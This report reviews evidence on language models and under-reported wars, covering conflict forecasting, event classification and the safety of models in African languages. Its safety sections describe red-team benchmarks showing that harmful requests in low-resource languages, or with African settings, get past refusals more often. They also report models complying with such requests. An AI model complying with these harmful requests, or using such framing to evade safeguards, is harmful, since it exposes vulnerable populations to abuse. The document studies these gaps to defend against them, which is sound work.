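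Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems have since answered different ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

A system that searches the web should have information about last month's events, which the models in Nemkova's main test lacked. It might still do worse on an under-covered war because it would find fewer reports. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* could have had this problem, because it had no direct access to ACLED and relied on web searches for the ACLED questions.

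Sudden new wars are hard to predict with any method. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a paper on a contest to forecast conflict deaths, tested several simple statistical models on past years. After war broke out in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Sudan, one of the models did worse for 2021 to 2023 than a model that predicted no deaths anywhere. The war in Ukraine was no easier to foresee from the historical record than the other two, even though Ukraine is better known.

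### Telling battles from attacks on civilians

Labelling an event should be easier than forecasting one, because the model can read what happened. Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested labelling in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, using 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, dated 2020 to 2024. Nigeria is fighting jihadists in the north-east, and Cameroon faces both jihadists and English-speaking separatists. The models read ACLED's short description of each event and chose one of six categories, including battles, violence against civilians, protests and riots. Muki and Owolabi compared the answers with ACLED's labels.

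They focused on two mistakes: false illegitimation, where the model labels a battle as an attack on civilians, and false legitimation, where it labels an attack on civilians as a battle.

False illegitimation harms the soldiers or rebels who fought a battle by accusing them of an atrocity they didn't commit. It can also hurt civilians indirectly, by wasting investigators' time and making true accusations easier to dismiss, as the faked massacre reports in the Sahel did. False legitimation records a massacre as combat, which harms the victims and their families because nobody looks for the killers.

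ACLED's labels are a little misleading because they describe who fought whom, not whether either side acted lawfully. A battle between two armed groups can still involve war crimes.

Muki and Owolabi tested four small models that anyone can download, and two that they had trained further on African conflict data:

| Model | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians: Cameroon | Nigeria | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles: Cameroon | Nigeria |
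|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.3% | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Gemma's 18.29% in Cameroon is 62 of 339 battles. Gemma never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because it used the label "violence against civilians" very freely, even for a curfew in Nigeria's Plateau State. A model that uses a label too often will catch nearly every real case, as Llama did by constantly answering "yes" in the forecasting test.

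Some of Gemma's mistakes are also debatable. In one event, gunmen killed three Nigerian police officers and abducted foreign workers. ACLED counts this as a battle, while Gemma classified it as violence against civilians, a label that could also be defended because of the abductions.

False legitimation was rarer, but some cases were clear. In one, Cameroonian soldiers shot dead a man they had mistaken for a separatist, and both Mistral and OLMo labelled the killing a battle. A monitoring group that relied on either model would have recorded his death as a combat death.

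Adding a few solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With three examples, Gemma's false illegitimations in Cameroon fell from 62 to 22, but its false legitimations rose from zero to nine. Mistral's false illegitimations doubled from 16 to 32.

### Models trained on African conflict data

AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA made few mistakes of either kind. Muki and Owolabi built the first from ConfliBERT, a small model trained on texts about conflict, and the second from Meta's Llama. They trained both on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. The two models classified 94% to 97% of events correctly, while the four ordinary models classified 62% to 70% correctly in Cameroon and 65% to 79% in Nigeria.

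The comparison may overstate how well the adapted models perform. The test events also came from ACLED, and Muki and Owolabi don't say whether they excluded those events from the training data. A model trained on an event and its label could have memorised the answer. When they checked which parts of the text most influenced AfroConfliBERT, a punctuation mark had the most influence in 8 of 20 events, which suggests that the model had partly learned ACLED's writing style.

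Learning a database's conventions can explain much of such a gap. Several of the ordinary models' mistakes in Cameroon involved looting, which ACLED often files under "strategic developments". All four labelled one case of militants looting houses as violence against civilians, as a person who had never read ACLED's codebook might.

Meher found a similar gap with newer models and attacks from around the world. After training on attacks from before 2017, ConfliBERT correctly labelled 79.7% of a sample of later attacks. Without such training, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 65.9% correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 56.5%. Gemini was about as good as ConfliBERT at recognising bombings. All three newer models did very poorly on attacks that the database lists as "unknown", because the prompt gave no guidance on when human coders use that label. Better instructions might close part of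 the gap, including in Africa.

Loaded language also changed the adapted models' answers much less often. In the Nigerian test, adding "unprovoked" to a description changed the chosen category in 21% of cases across all six models, compared with 4% for neutral changes such as a different day of the week. When Muki and Owolabi added phrases that condemned the attackers, OLMo's answer changed in 34% of cases and AfroConfliBERT's in 8%. AfroConfliBERT's answer never changed in the cases from Cameroon.

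This weakness could matter a lot in the Sahel, where armies and rebels write many of the first reports of an attack. ACLED's descriptions are fairly neutral summaries, written by people who have already decided what happened. Muki and Owolabi did not include any army statements about "neutralised terrorists", which would be a harder test.

Muki and Owolabi also conclude that all six models favour governments, because they label a smaller share of events as violence against civilians when soldiers or police are involved. For AfroConfliBERT in Nigeria, the difference was 30.7 percentage points. But that measure doesn't account for how many events in each group really were violence against civilians. Half of the 1,000 Nigerian events involved state forces, and AfroConfliBERT mislabelled only 28 of the 1,000. Even if all 28 mistakes had favoured the state, they would explain less than six points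 of the gap. At least 25 points must come from ACLED's labels, which record more attacks on civilians by other armed groups in this sample.

Better evidence of bias comes from events that ACLED does label as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise such an attack if state forces carried it out. Further training on African data reduced the number of mistakes AfroConfliLLAMA made, but the model was still 6.6 points less likely to recognise attacks by state forces.

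These results do not show that models do worse on under-covered wars. Nigeria is in the same tier as Ukraine for articles per event, Cameroon is not in Nemkova's sample, and Muki and Owolabi included no heavily covered war. The four ordinary models were 4 to 10 points less accurate on Cameroon than on Nigeria, but the two samples had different mixes of events. The models are also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

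### Instructions in Lingala and Burmese

Language could cause a disparity even if a model labels English reports well. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether texts described human rights violations. They translated only the instructions, including into Burmese and Lingala, a language of the DRC.

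The larger models performed well. Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.83 in the two languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.78. Two small downloadable models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scored below 0.60 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the harmless texts. Half of the texts described violations, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67.

Nemkova and colleagues attribute the larger models' stability to how developers trained them, not to their size. The experiment can't separate the two, because the models that failed were also small. Either way, an aid group that can pay for a commercial model gets fairly consistent results, while one that relies on a small free model may get many false alarms when its staff write in Lingala.

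The result is evidence that models don't stop working properly as soon as someone uses a language from an under-covered war. But the texts were Russian and Ukrainian posts about the war in Ukraine, and English news reports. A Congolese group would often give instructions in French about posts in Lingala, and the study didn't test whether a model could recognise a massacre in such posts.

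## Safety tests in African languages

The Lingala experiment tested whether models could recognise violence. Safety tests instead check whether a model refuses harmful requests written in an African language. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

Most African languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text and few tools for training or testing models. Safety tuning may work less well in them. This problem is separate from a lack of news coverage, although many people living through under-reported wars face both.

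### How much text and testing each language has

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) from Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for Africa, assess which African languages are ready for safety testing. They start with the text that models learn from. Of the more than 4 billion documents in FineWeb2, a public collection of non-English web pages, 605 million are in Russian and 332 million are in French, while less than 0.5% are in African languages. Wikipedia has editions in 53 African languages, but together they contain under 5% of its articles, compared with 4.6% for German alone.

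Models also perform worse in these languages. On seven tasks, including reading comprehension and arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. In another check, when asked questions in Tigrinya or Bambara, GPT-4o often failed to answer in the same language. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Azime and colleagues sort the languages into four levels. The lowest, "foundational support needed", contains every African language missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. The only exception is Nigerian Pidgin. They divide the other languages among the top three levels based on how much text FineWeb2 has in each language, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy.

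| Level | Entries | Languages of current conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Swahili |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Oromo |
| Emerging | 33 | Bambara, Mooré, Tamasheq, Nigerian Fulfulde, Tigrinya, Kanuri, Lingala, Sango, Dinka, Nuer |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Sudanese Arabic, Fur, Masalit, Songhay |

The last row is based on the FLORES-200 rule because the report names only a couple of examples at that level. Fulfulde is harder to place because it has many varieties. The report ranks Nigerian Fulfulde, but herders in central Mali speak another variety, which the rule would put at the lowest level.

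"Fully ready" means that researchers have enough material to include a language in a safety test, not that models are safe in that language. The report gives no cut-off scores or weights for its four criteria, and the policy criterion has little to do with what a model will refuse. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have a national AI policy, and Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Sudan are not among them.

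The levels don't closely match news coverage either. Somali is rated fully ready, although Somalia is in Nemkova's lowest tier for articles per event. Mali's main language, Bambara, is rated only emerging, although Mali is in the same tier as Ukraine.

### Why English safety tuning may not carry over

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. A model trained on very little Bambara may not generalize from those examples to a Bambara request to stir up a mob. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that sparse training text is the main bottleneck. Safety tuning helps most in languages that the model already handles well.

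Writing systems can add to the difficulty. Models process text in short pieces, and they break the Ge'ez script, which Amharic and Tigrinya use, into many more pieces than the Latin alphabet. Some harms are also local. One study in the review found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe.

The best-known evidence is from 2023, when GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones. Adapting a model to a new language, such as by training a free model on Bambara, can also weaken its existing safety tuning, even if the new training text is harmless.

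More encouragingly, the review reports that models show a similar pattern of internal activity when they refuse requests in different languages, so developers may not need to teach refusal again in each one. But the shared pattern can only help if the model understands a request well enough to recognise it as harmful, so a model could refuse reliably in Swahili and still fail in Mooré.

The review lists only three safety or truthfulness benchmarks for African languages, but many for Asia. It omits at least one African-language benchmark that appeared two months before the review.

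### Four Nigerian languages and one model

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each of four Nigerian languages and matching requests in English.

| Language | Requests refused (approximate) |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

With 14 requests, one answer changes a rate by seven percentage points, so the ranking of the four languages is uncertain. The drop from English is much larger, but two features of the design could exaggerate it. The software that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in Hausa could count as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while the others had a cultural framing that made them less direct. The same framing might have lowered refusals in English too.

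Faruna also calculates how much of the English refusal behaviour disappears in each language:

drift = 1 − refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English

For Hausa this gives 1 − 40 ÷ 90 = 0.56. The published figure is 0.50, which is 90% minus 40%. The published drift for the other three languages is too low for the same reason.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Having people judge the answers avoids the problem of searching for English phrases. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. It used 400 harmful requests written or adapted for a Nigerian setting, 100 each on hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and ethnic or cultural stereotypes. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had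 understood the request. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or 120 answers for each model in each language.

| Model | Harmful answers: English | Yoruba | Requests understood: English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 74% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 68% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
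| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English, a difference far too large to be chance, and its refusal rate fell from 47% to 1%. But four of the six models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba. Someone who saw only the first two columns of figures might conclude that Yoruba speakers were usually better protected.

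### How poor comprehension can look like safety

A model can't give useful help with a request it doesn't understand. If harmful answers require understanding, the attack success rate depends on two things:

attack success rate = share of requests understood × share of those it complies with

In this example with invented figures, Model A understands 28% of harmful requests in Yoruba and complies with 60% of those, so its measured attack success rate is 17% (0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168). Model B understands 95% and complies with 20% of those, so its measured rate is 19%. Model A gets the better score, but it is three times as likely to help when it understands the request. If Model A's developer improves its Yoruba without changing its safety tuning, its attack success rate could rise towards 60%.

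Cohere trained its model Aya 101 on 101 languages, including Yoruba. The model gave harmful answers to 60% of the English requests and 25% of the Yoruba ones, and the whole difference comes from its poorer comprehension of Yoruba. Among the requests it understood, it gave harmful answers to 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, so it was about equally willing to help in both languages.

For Llama 3.3, the same division gives 22% in English and 100% in Yoruba, so the model's problem was worse than the raw rates suggest. For Gemini, it gives 13% in English and 7% in Yoruba. Gemini interpreted nearly every prompt correctly and still refused, which is consistent with refusals carrying over to languages a model handles well.

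These adjusted figures are rough because the comprehension scores are unreliable. Annotators marked Llama 3.1 8B as giving harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understanding only 8%. It sometimes just repeated the request, which they may have counted as a harmful answer. They marked GPT-4o Mini as understanding only half the English requests, which is implausible. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators probably counted many refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done this for Gemini, which refused 69% and scored 98% for comprehension.

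Nigerian Pidgin offers a cleaner comparison because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. Five of the six models understood it better than Yoruba, but four of the six gave more harmful answers in it than in English, with increases of 5 to 15 points. For political manipulation, the category closest to wartime propaganda, models refused 40% of requests in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba.

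The confusion also occurs outside Yoruba. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of another multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on harmful requests that mixed languages. About 30% of its answers were confused, but sorting answers only into safe and unsafe would have given the model a safety score of 96%.

### Newer models in seven languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by adding a third label for answers that miss the point, alongside those for complying with a harmful request and refusing it. It tested 16 models, several of them recent, in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. The African-language figures below leave out isiXhosa because one model's results for it were missing.

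| Model | Complied: English | African languages | Missed the point: English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
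| Average of all 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, attack success hardly changed between English and the African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, and answers that did not address the prompt made up most of the difference. This is weak evidence that speakers of African languages face more harmful output, and much stronger evidence that models understand these languages less well.

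The average also obscures a large difference between two models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 complied slightly less often in African languages than in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more than twice as often. A small aid group or a local developer might well choose Haiku because it is cheaper.

A model that understands a language better can give harmful answers to requests it would once have misunderstood. On prompts that Akinode and colleagues wrote for African settings, the share of Amharic answers that missed the point fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while the share that complied rose from 13% to 18%. But compliance doesn't always rise with comprehension. When requests mixed an African language with English, as many bilingual people do when they talk, models missed the point less often, and average compliance fell slightly for all six models in the published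 comparison.

### African subjects in English

TukaBench also separates the language of a request from its subject. Its harmful prompts come in three sets: 100 from an existing American-style benchmark, the same 100 rewritten for African settings, and 343 new ones by writers in Nigeria. All three exist in English as well as in the African languages. The averages below use the published rates for nine of the models, weighted equally.

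| Set of prompts | Attack success in English | Attack success in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Western setting | 6% | 15% |
| Rewritten for African settings | 17% | 20% |
| New, written in Nigeria | 22% | 20% |

Translating the original prompts from English into an African language more than doubled the attack success rate, and adapting them to African settings while keeping them in English nearly tripled it. The second result is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis so far, because it suggests that safety tuning is weaker on African subjects even when the user writes in perfect English. For example, a chatbot may refuse an American who asks about forging exam results more often than a Nigerian who asks the same thing and names the actual exam.

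Other explanations are possible. Akinode and colleagues warn that the rewritten prompts contain more names and details than the originals and are not exact equivalents. Prompts rewritten for Poland in similar detail might also get past more refusals, but nobody has tried this. The original benchmark has been public since 2024, so models may also have seen it in training, which would lower the 6%.

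The bottom row calls for more caution because the team discarded new prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This filtering would have raised the attack success rate in English and made the gap between languages look smaller. The new prompts that were kept make up 343 of the 543 harmful prompts in each language, so the overall averages of 15.8% and 17.2% probably also understate the effect of language.

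### People and AI judges disagree

Most of these figures depend on an AI model judging answers in languages it may not understand well. Akinode and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's labels by having three native speakers of each of six languages label five models' answers to the same 50 requests. GPT-4.1 matched the native speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better overall.

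| Language | Complied, according to people | Refused | Missed the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 48% | 43% | 10% |
| Chichewa | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Yoruba | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Swahili | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| Igbo | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Amharic | 22% | 15% | 63% |

Human labellers found that the five models complied with 33% of requests across these languages. GPT-4.1's labels imply a rate of 18% for the same models on the full set of prompts. The 50 requests that people labelled may have been harder than the rest, but if GPT-4.1 missed that many harmful answers, the true gap between English and African languages could be much wider than the published averages show. It is impossible to tell, because people did not label the English answers.

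Hausa and Amharic are both spoken in areas with large conflicts. The models understood harmful requests in Hausa and often helped with them. In Amharic, they mostly misunderstood the requests and refused fewer than one in six. A company that looked only at attack success rates would therefore wrongly conclude that the models were safer in Amharic.

The eight models with published results also failed to address harmless requests 13% of the time in English and 28% of the time in the African languages. The refusal figures are less believable, because GPT-5.2 reportedly refused 72 of 100 harmless English requests, which would make it nearly unusable. The judge's standard instructions described the user's prompt as a harmful request, which may have affected how it labelled responses to harmless ones.

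### AfriGuard

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and is by some of the same researchers as the readiness report. They started with about 500 local scenarios for each language and had Grok 3 write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. In one scenario, fraudsters impersonate aid agencies helping refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. A safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one is a request for help with the fraud. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labels and corrected the machine translations. The dataset has about 2,000 prompts per language, each with an English version.

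Pairing the prompts makes it harder for a model to do well by refusing everything about Goma, and also identifies models that answer everything. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the risk, and separately on its language.

| Model | Handling of risk: African languages | English | Quality of language: African languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
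| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap between English and these ten languages is about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the best commercial model, and 44 for a small free one. Luna's users therefore seem to get almost the same protection in these languages as in English. The judge comes from the same company and model family as Luna, so its scores may be too favorable, but Gemini's gap is also only about five points. In the earlier experiment with instructions in Lingala and Burmese, large models were also stable, while small ones were not.

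One of the judge's labels was for answers that were harmless only because they were incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in the African languages. Llama's score is so low partly because they don't count such answers as safe behaviour, and a test that only looked for harmful content would have given it a higher score.

AfriGuard's human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels. Agreement was much higher than in TukaBench, but AfriGuard's reviewers saw a label and said whether they agreed with it, while TukaBench's native speakers chose their own labels first. People are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves.

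Azime and colleagues also tested guardrail models, which are separate filters that check whether a prompt is safe. Nearly half had an F1 score of about 53% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages. Meta's Llama Guard models tended to miss harmful prompts, while several others flagged too many harmless ones. If a local developer adds a filter to a free model, both the filter and the model's own safeguards could therefore be weak.

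To choose a judge, Azime and colleagues asked several models to assess other models' answers, and some of the requests failed or were blocked. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to assess 5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 3% of the safe prompts in English and 11% of those in African languages. Judging an answer isn't the same as responding to a user, but this is evidence that safeguards can be stricter in African languages as well as weaker. Stricter safeguards might be the bigger obstacle for someone documenting a massacre in Amharic.

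### A public contest and a government test

The largest collection of harmful prompts came from a contest run by GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone operators, and Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, and the final benchmark includes 4,216 of them. Of those, 33.4% are in Swahili, 21.6% in Hausa and 3.3% in Amharic.

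The organisers removed duplicates and badly formatted entries, scored the rest partly on originality and cultural detail, and kept only prompts that reliably produced a harmful answer. It therefore does not follow that one attempt in ten worked. Because of this selection, the collection has a success rate of about 100% against the models in the contest and does not show how often they fail on ordinary harmful requests. It would be useful for testing new models, although comparing the results with English would require an equivalent English set.

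Governments have run one relevant test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners that included Kenya. It put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two freely downloadable models in ten languages, of which Kiswahili was the only African one. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI judges and human experts disagreed substantially in several languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. The smaller gap in Kiswahili is weak evidence about Bambara, because Kiswahili has more digital text than almost any other language of sub-Saharan Africa.

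### Armed conflict is mostly missing

None of these tests has a category for armed conflict, and none publishes a count of the prompts that concern it. The nearest categories give an upper limit at best:

| Test | Nearest categories |
|---|---|
| TukaBench, prompts written in Nigeria | 115 of 343 on physical harm, 18 on harassment or discrimination, 13 on disinformation |
| Yoruba and Pidgin study | 100 of 400 on hate speech, 100 on political manipulation |
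| GSMA benchmark | 9.3% on misinformation, 6.3% on violence, 6.1% on hate or harassment |
| LSR | Some of 14 on targeted violence |
| AfriGuard | Violence, hate and political manipulation are three of ten categories |

Much of what these tests cover has nothing to do with war. The physical harm prompts in TukaBench include some about mob justice, for instance, and the political prompts in the Yoruba study are mainly about Nigerian elections. Some prompts are more closely related to war, such as requests to inflame tension between ethnic groups, which could get people killed in central Nigeria. But nobody has systematically asked models to justify a massacre by the Malian army, identify supposed rebel sympathisers in a Burkinabe town or write recruitment material for JNIM.

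The main conflict languages in the tests are Hausa, Amharic, Oromo and Swahili. AfriGuard, TukaBench, LSR and the Yoruba study all leave out Bambara, Mooré, Tamasheq, Fulfulde, Tigrinya, Somali, Kanuri, Sango, Dinka and Nuer. None of these is among the eight most common languages in GSMA's benchmark, which make up 95% of it, so any prompts in them must be in the remaining 5%. Somali is the oddest omission, since the readiness report rates it fully ready.

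For many people in the Sahel, the missing languages may matter less than this list suggests. Chatbot users there are more likely than their neighbours to have been to school in French, and Anthropic found little difference between French and English in its own tests. The risk would grow if people who speak only Mooré or Bambara started using chatbots through voice assistants. TukaBench's English results also suggest that a request in a well-tested language may still get past a model's safeguards if its subject is African.

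Several recent frontier models have had at least one test in African languages. They include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. AfriGuard also tested whether Claude Opus 5 could classify harmful prompts, but not how it would answer them. None of the tests covers the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026.

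## Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed many remedies but measured the effects of only a few, nearly always on test scores. No study has followed people in a war zone to see whether a change to a chatbot helped them.

| Remedy | Who would act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report results by coverage tier | Researchers, AI companies | Proposed only |
| Publish how much training data concerns each conflict | AI companies | Proposed only |
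| Test conflict sensitivity before release | AI companies, safety institutes | A test exists, and one newer model did far better on it |
| Run matched audits | Outside auditors | Proposed only |
| Build safety data and filters with native speakers | Researchers, developers | Measured gains on tests |
| Train classifiers on African conflict data | Researchers | Measured gains on tests |
| Support local journalism and make it easier to find | Funders, publishers, AI companies | One small before-and-after test, with no clear gain |
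| Break down misuse figures by region | AI companies | Proposed only |
| Set up African safety institutions | African Union, governments, donors | Some funding, no measured effect |

### Reporting results by coverage tier

Nemkova wants anyone who tests a model on conflict tasks to publish a separate score for each of the three tiers of countries, which are grouped by articles per event. Researchers already have the data, so this would take almost no extra work. An overall score can hide a serious weakness, such as GPT-4o's failure to predict six of Somalia's seven escalations. Nemkova points out that an aid agency could not have learned of this weakness from any model card, and that most agencies can't run the test themselves. The argument for tiers is based on a precedent in language research, where publishing a score for each language revealed disparities that averages had hidden.

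The main danger is small samples. Nemkova's most-covered tier had only five escalations. When given event counts, each model caught three of the five (60%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 88%. Researchers should publish the number of cases and false alarms next to each score. They should also list countries individually, since Mali and Ukraine share a tier.

Better reporting would not improve the forecasts. Adding limited ACLED event counts to the prompts did not improve them either, at least in the least-covered countries. For now, an agency should compare any language model with a simple baseline. One of Nemkova's baselines, which anyone could run in a spreadsheet, predicts escalation whenever deaths in the past 14 days exceed 1.3 times those of the 14 days before. In the least-covered countries, 21 of its 63 predictions of escalation were correct, compared with 8 of 43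 for GPT-4o with event counts.

Nemkova also calls for more labelled data on these wars. The evidence for this remedy is better, at least for classifying events, because the models trained on African conflict data made far fewer mistakes than general ones.

### Documenting the training data

Nemkova also asks developers to publish what share of their training data discusses each conflict and how that share relates to performance. They would not have to equalise the shares. Researchers could use the figures to check whether wars with little news coverage also have little training data, as much of the hypothesis assumes.

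A raw count could mislead, though, because it would treat a court judgment and a page of propaganda as equal. For example, the tens of thousands of Pravda pages in Common Crawl would make Ukraine look better documented. A large share also doesn't guarantee good answers, since Kryshtal found that models handled Ukraine and Gaza worst.

AI companies are secretive about training data, but outsiders could start with public collections such as FineWeb2. They could draw 1,000 random documents that mention Burkina Faso, have people who know the country read them, and record how many concern the war and who published them. If 10% concerned the war, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

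### Conflict sensitivity tests before release

Kryshtal wants companies and government safety institutes to add conflict sensitivity to their standard tests. In May 2026 he wrote that no national institute tested for it, although the UN, the OECD and more than 35 humanitarian organisations use the principle in their work. He has released his test, so a company could run it before every launch.

His test checks for eleven failures, two of which are especially relevant to under-reported wars. A model may give undue weight to whichever side has more material in English, or it may call every situation "complex and tense" and fail to note when violence escalates.

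The best evidence that developers can fix such problems is the sharp fall in failures between two generations of OpenAI's small models. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused it, and no one has published results from training a model for conflict sensitivity. Turning on a reasoning mode does not reliably reduce failures. It roughly halved Claude Sonnet 4's failures, but the test had only 90 conversations, so the drop could be chance. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with it.

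Two of a company's goals may also conflict. Anthropic tests for political even-handedness, which means presenting several perspectives on contested questions. Kryshtal thinks this is right for ordinary politics but not for atrocities on which courts have ruled. A model that had learned to present several perspectives on every question would do well on Anthropic's test but badly on his, so companies should run both.

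The harder objection is that someone has to decide what counts as settled when no court has ruled, as with most massacres in Burkina Faso. Test writers who treat the accused army's statements as correct may penalise models for accurate answers, while those who accept every accusation will reward models for repeating forgeries like the ones RFI and France 24 exposed.

Test writers could deal with this by sorting events into three groups. Where a court has ruled, the model should stand by the ruling. Where independent investigators have documented a killing but no court has ruled, it should explain who documented it, on what evidence, and what the accused say. Where nobody has been able to investigate, it should say so and explain why. The reviewers would need to include people from the country who are independent of its government, which for Burkina Faso may mean exiles.

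### A matched audit

An outside group could test directly whether chatbots repeat more propaganda about under-covered wars. It would put the same kinds of false claims, in the same languages, to the same chatbots about one well-covered war and one under-covered one. Here is a possible design:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Wars | Ukraine and Burkina Faso |
| False claims | 100 per war: 20 each on invented attacks, atrocity denial, foreign support for the enemy, forged documents or quotations, and leaders' achievements |
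| True claims | 50 per war, to catch chatbots that reject everything |
| Languages | English and French for both wars |
| Wording | Neutral and leading for false claims, neutral only for true ones |
| Repeats | 3 |
| Chatbots | 5 |
| Answers | 12,000 on false claims and 3,000 on true ones |

The number of claims matters much more than the number of answers. Suppose a chatbot repeats 10% of false claims about Ukraine and 20% of those about Burkina Faso. With independent answers, auditors would need about 200 per war for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But each claim produces 12 answers per chatbot, and a chatbot that falls for a claim once will probably do so again. If the correlation between those answers is 0.4 (a guess that a pilot could check), then:

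effective answers per claim = 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2

Dividing 200 by 2.2 gives about 90 claims per war, so using 100 leaves a small margin. With 30 claims per war, the auditors could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 10% against 29%. NewsGuard's best-known audit used 15 claims and the study that questioned it used 13, so neither could have settled this question even if it had covered a second war.

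The auditors should match claims by type, age and original audience. They should record how many articles debunk each claim and check whether that number predicts the mistakes, but they should not match claims by it, because a lack of debunking is one of the main ways sparse coverage could do harm. Half of the claims should favour each side, so that the audit doesn't test only for Kremlin narratives. The auditors should also repeat some of the questions with web search turned off.

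Finding 100 fact-checked false claims about Burkina Faso would be the hardest part. If fact-checkers have not published that many, the auditors would have to pay local researchers to investigate rumours, or include Mali and Niger and accept a less clean comparison.

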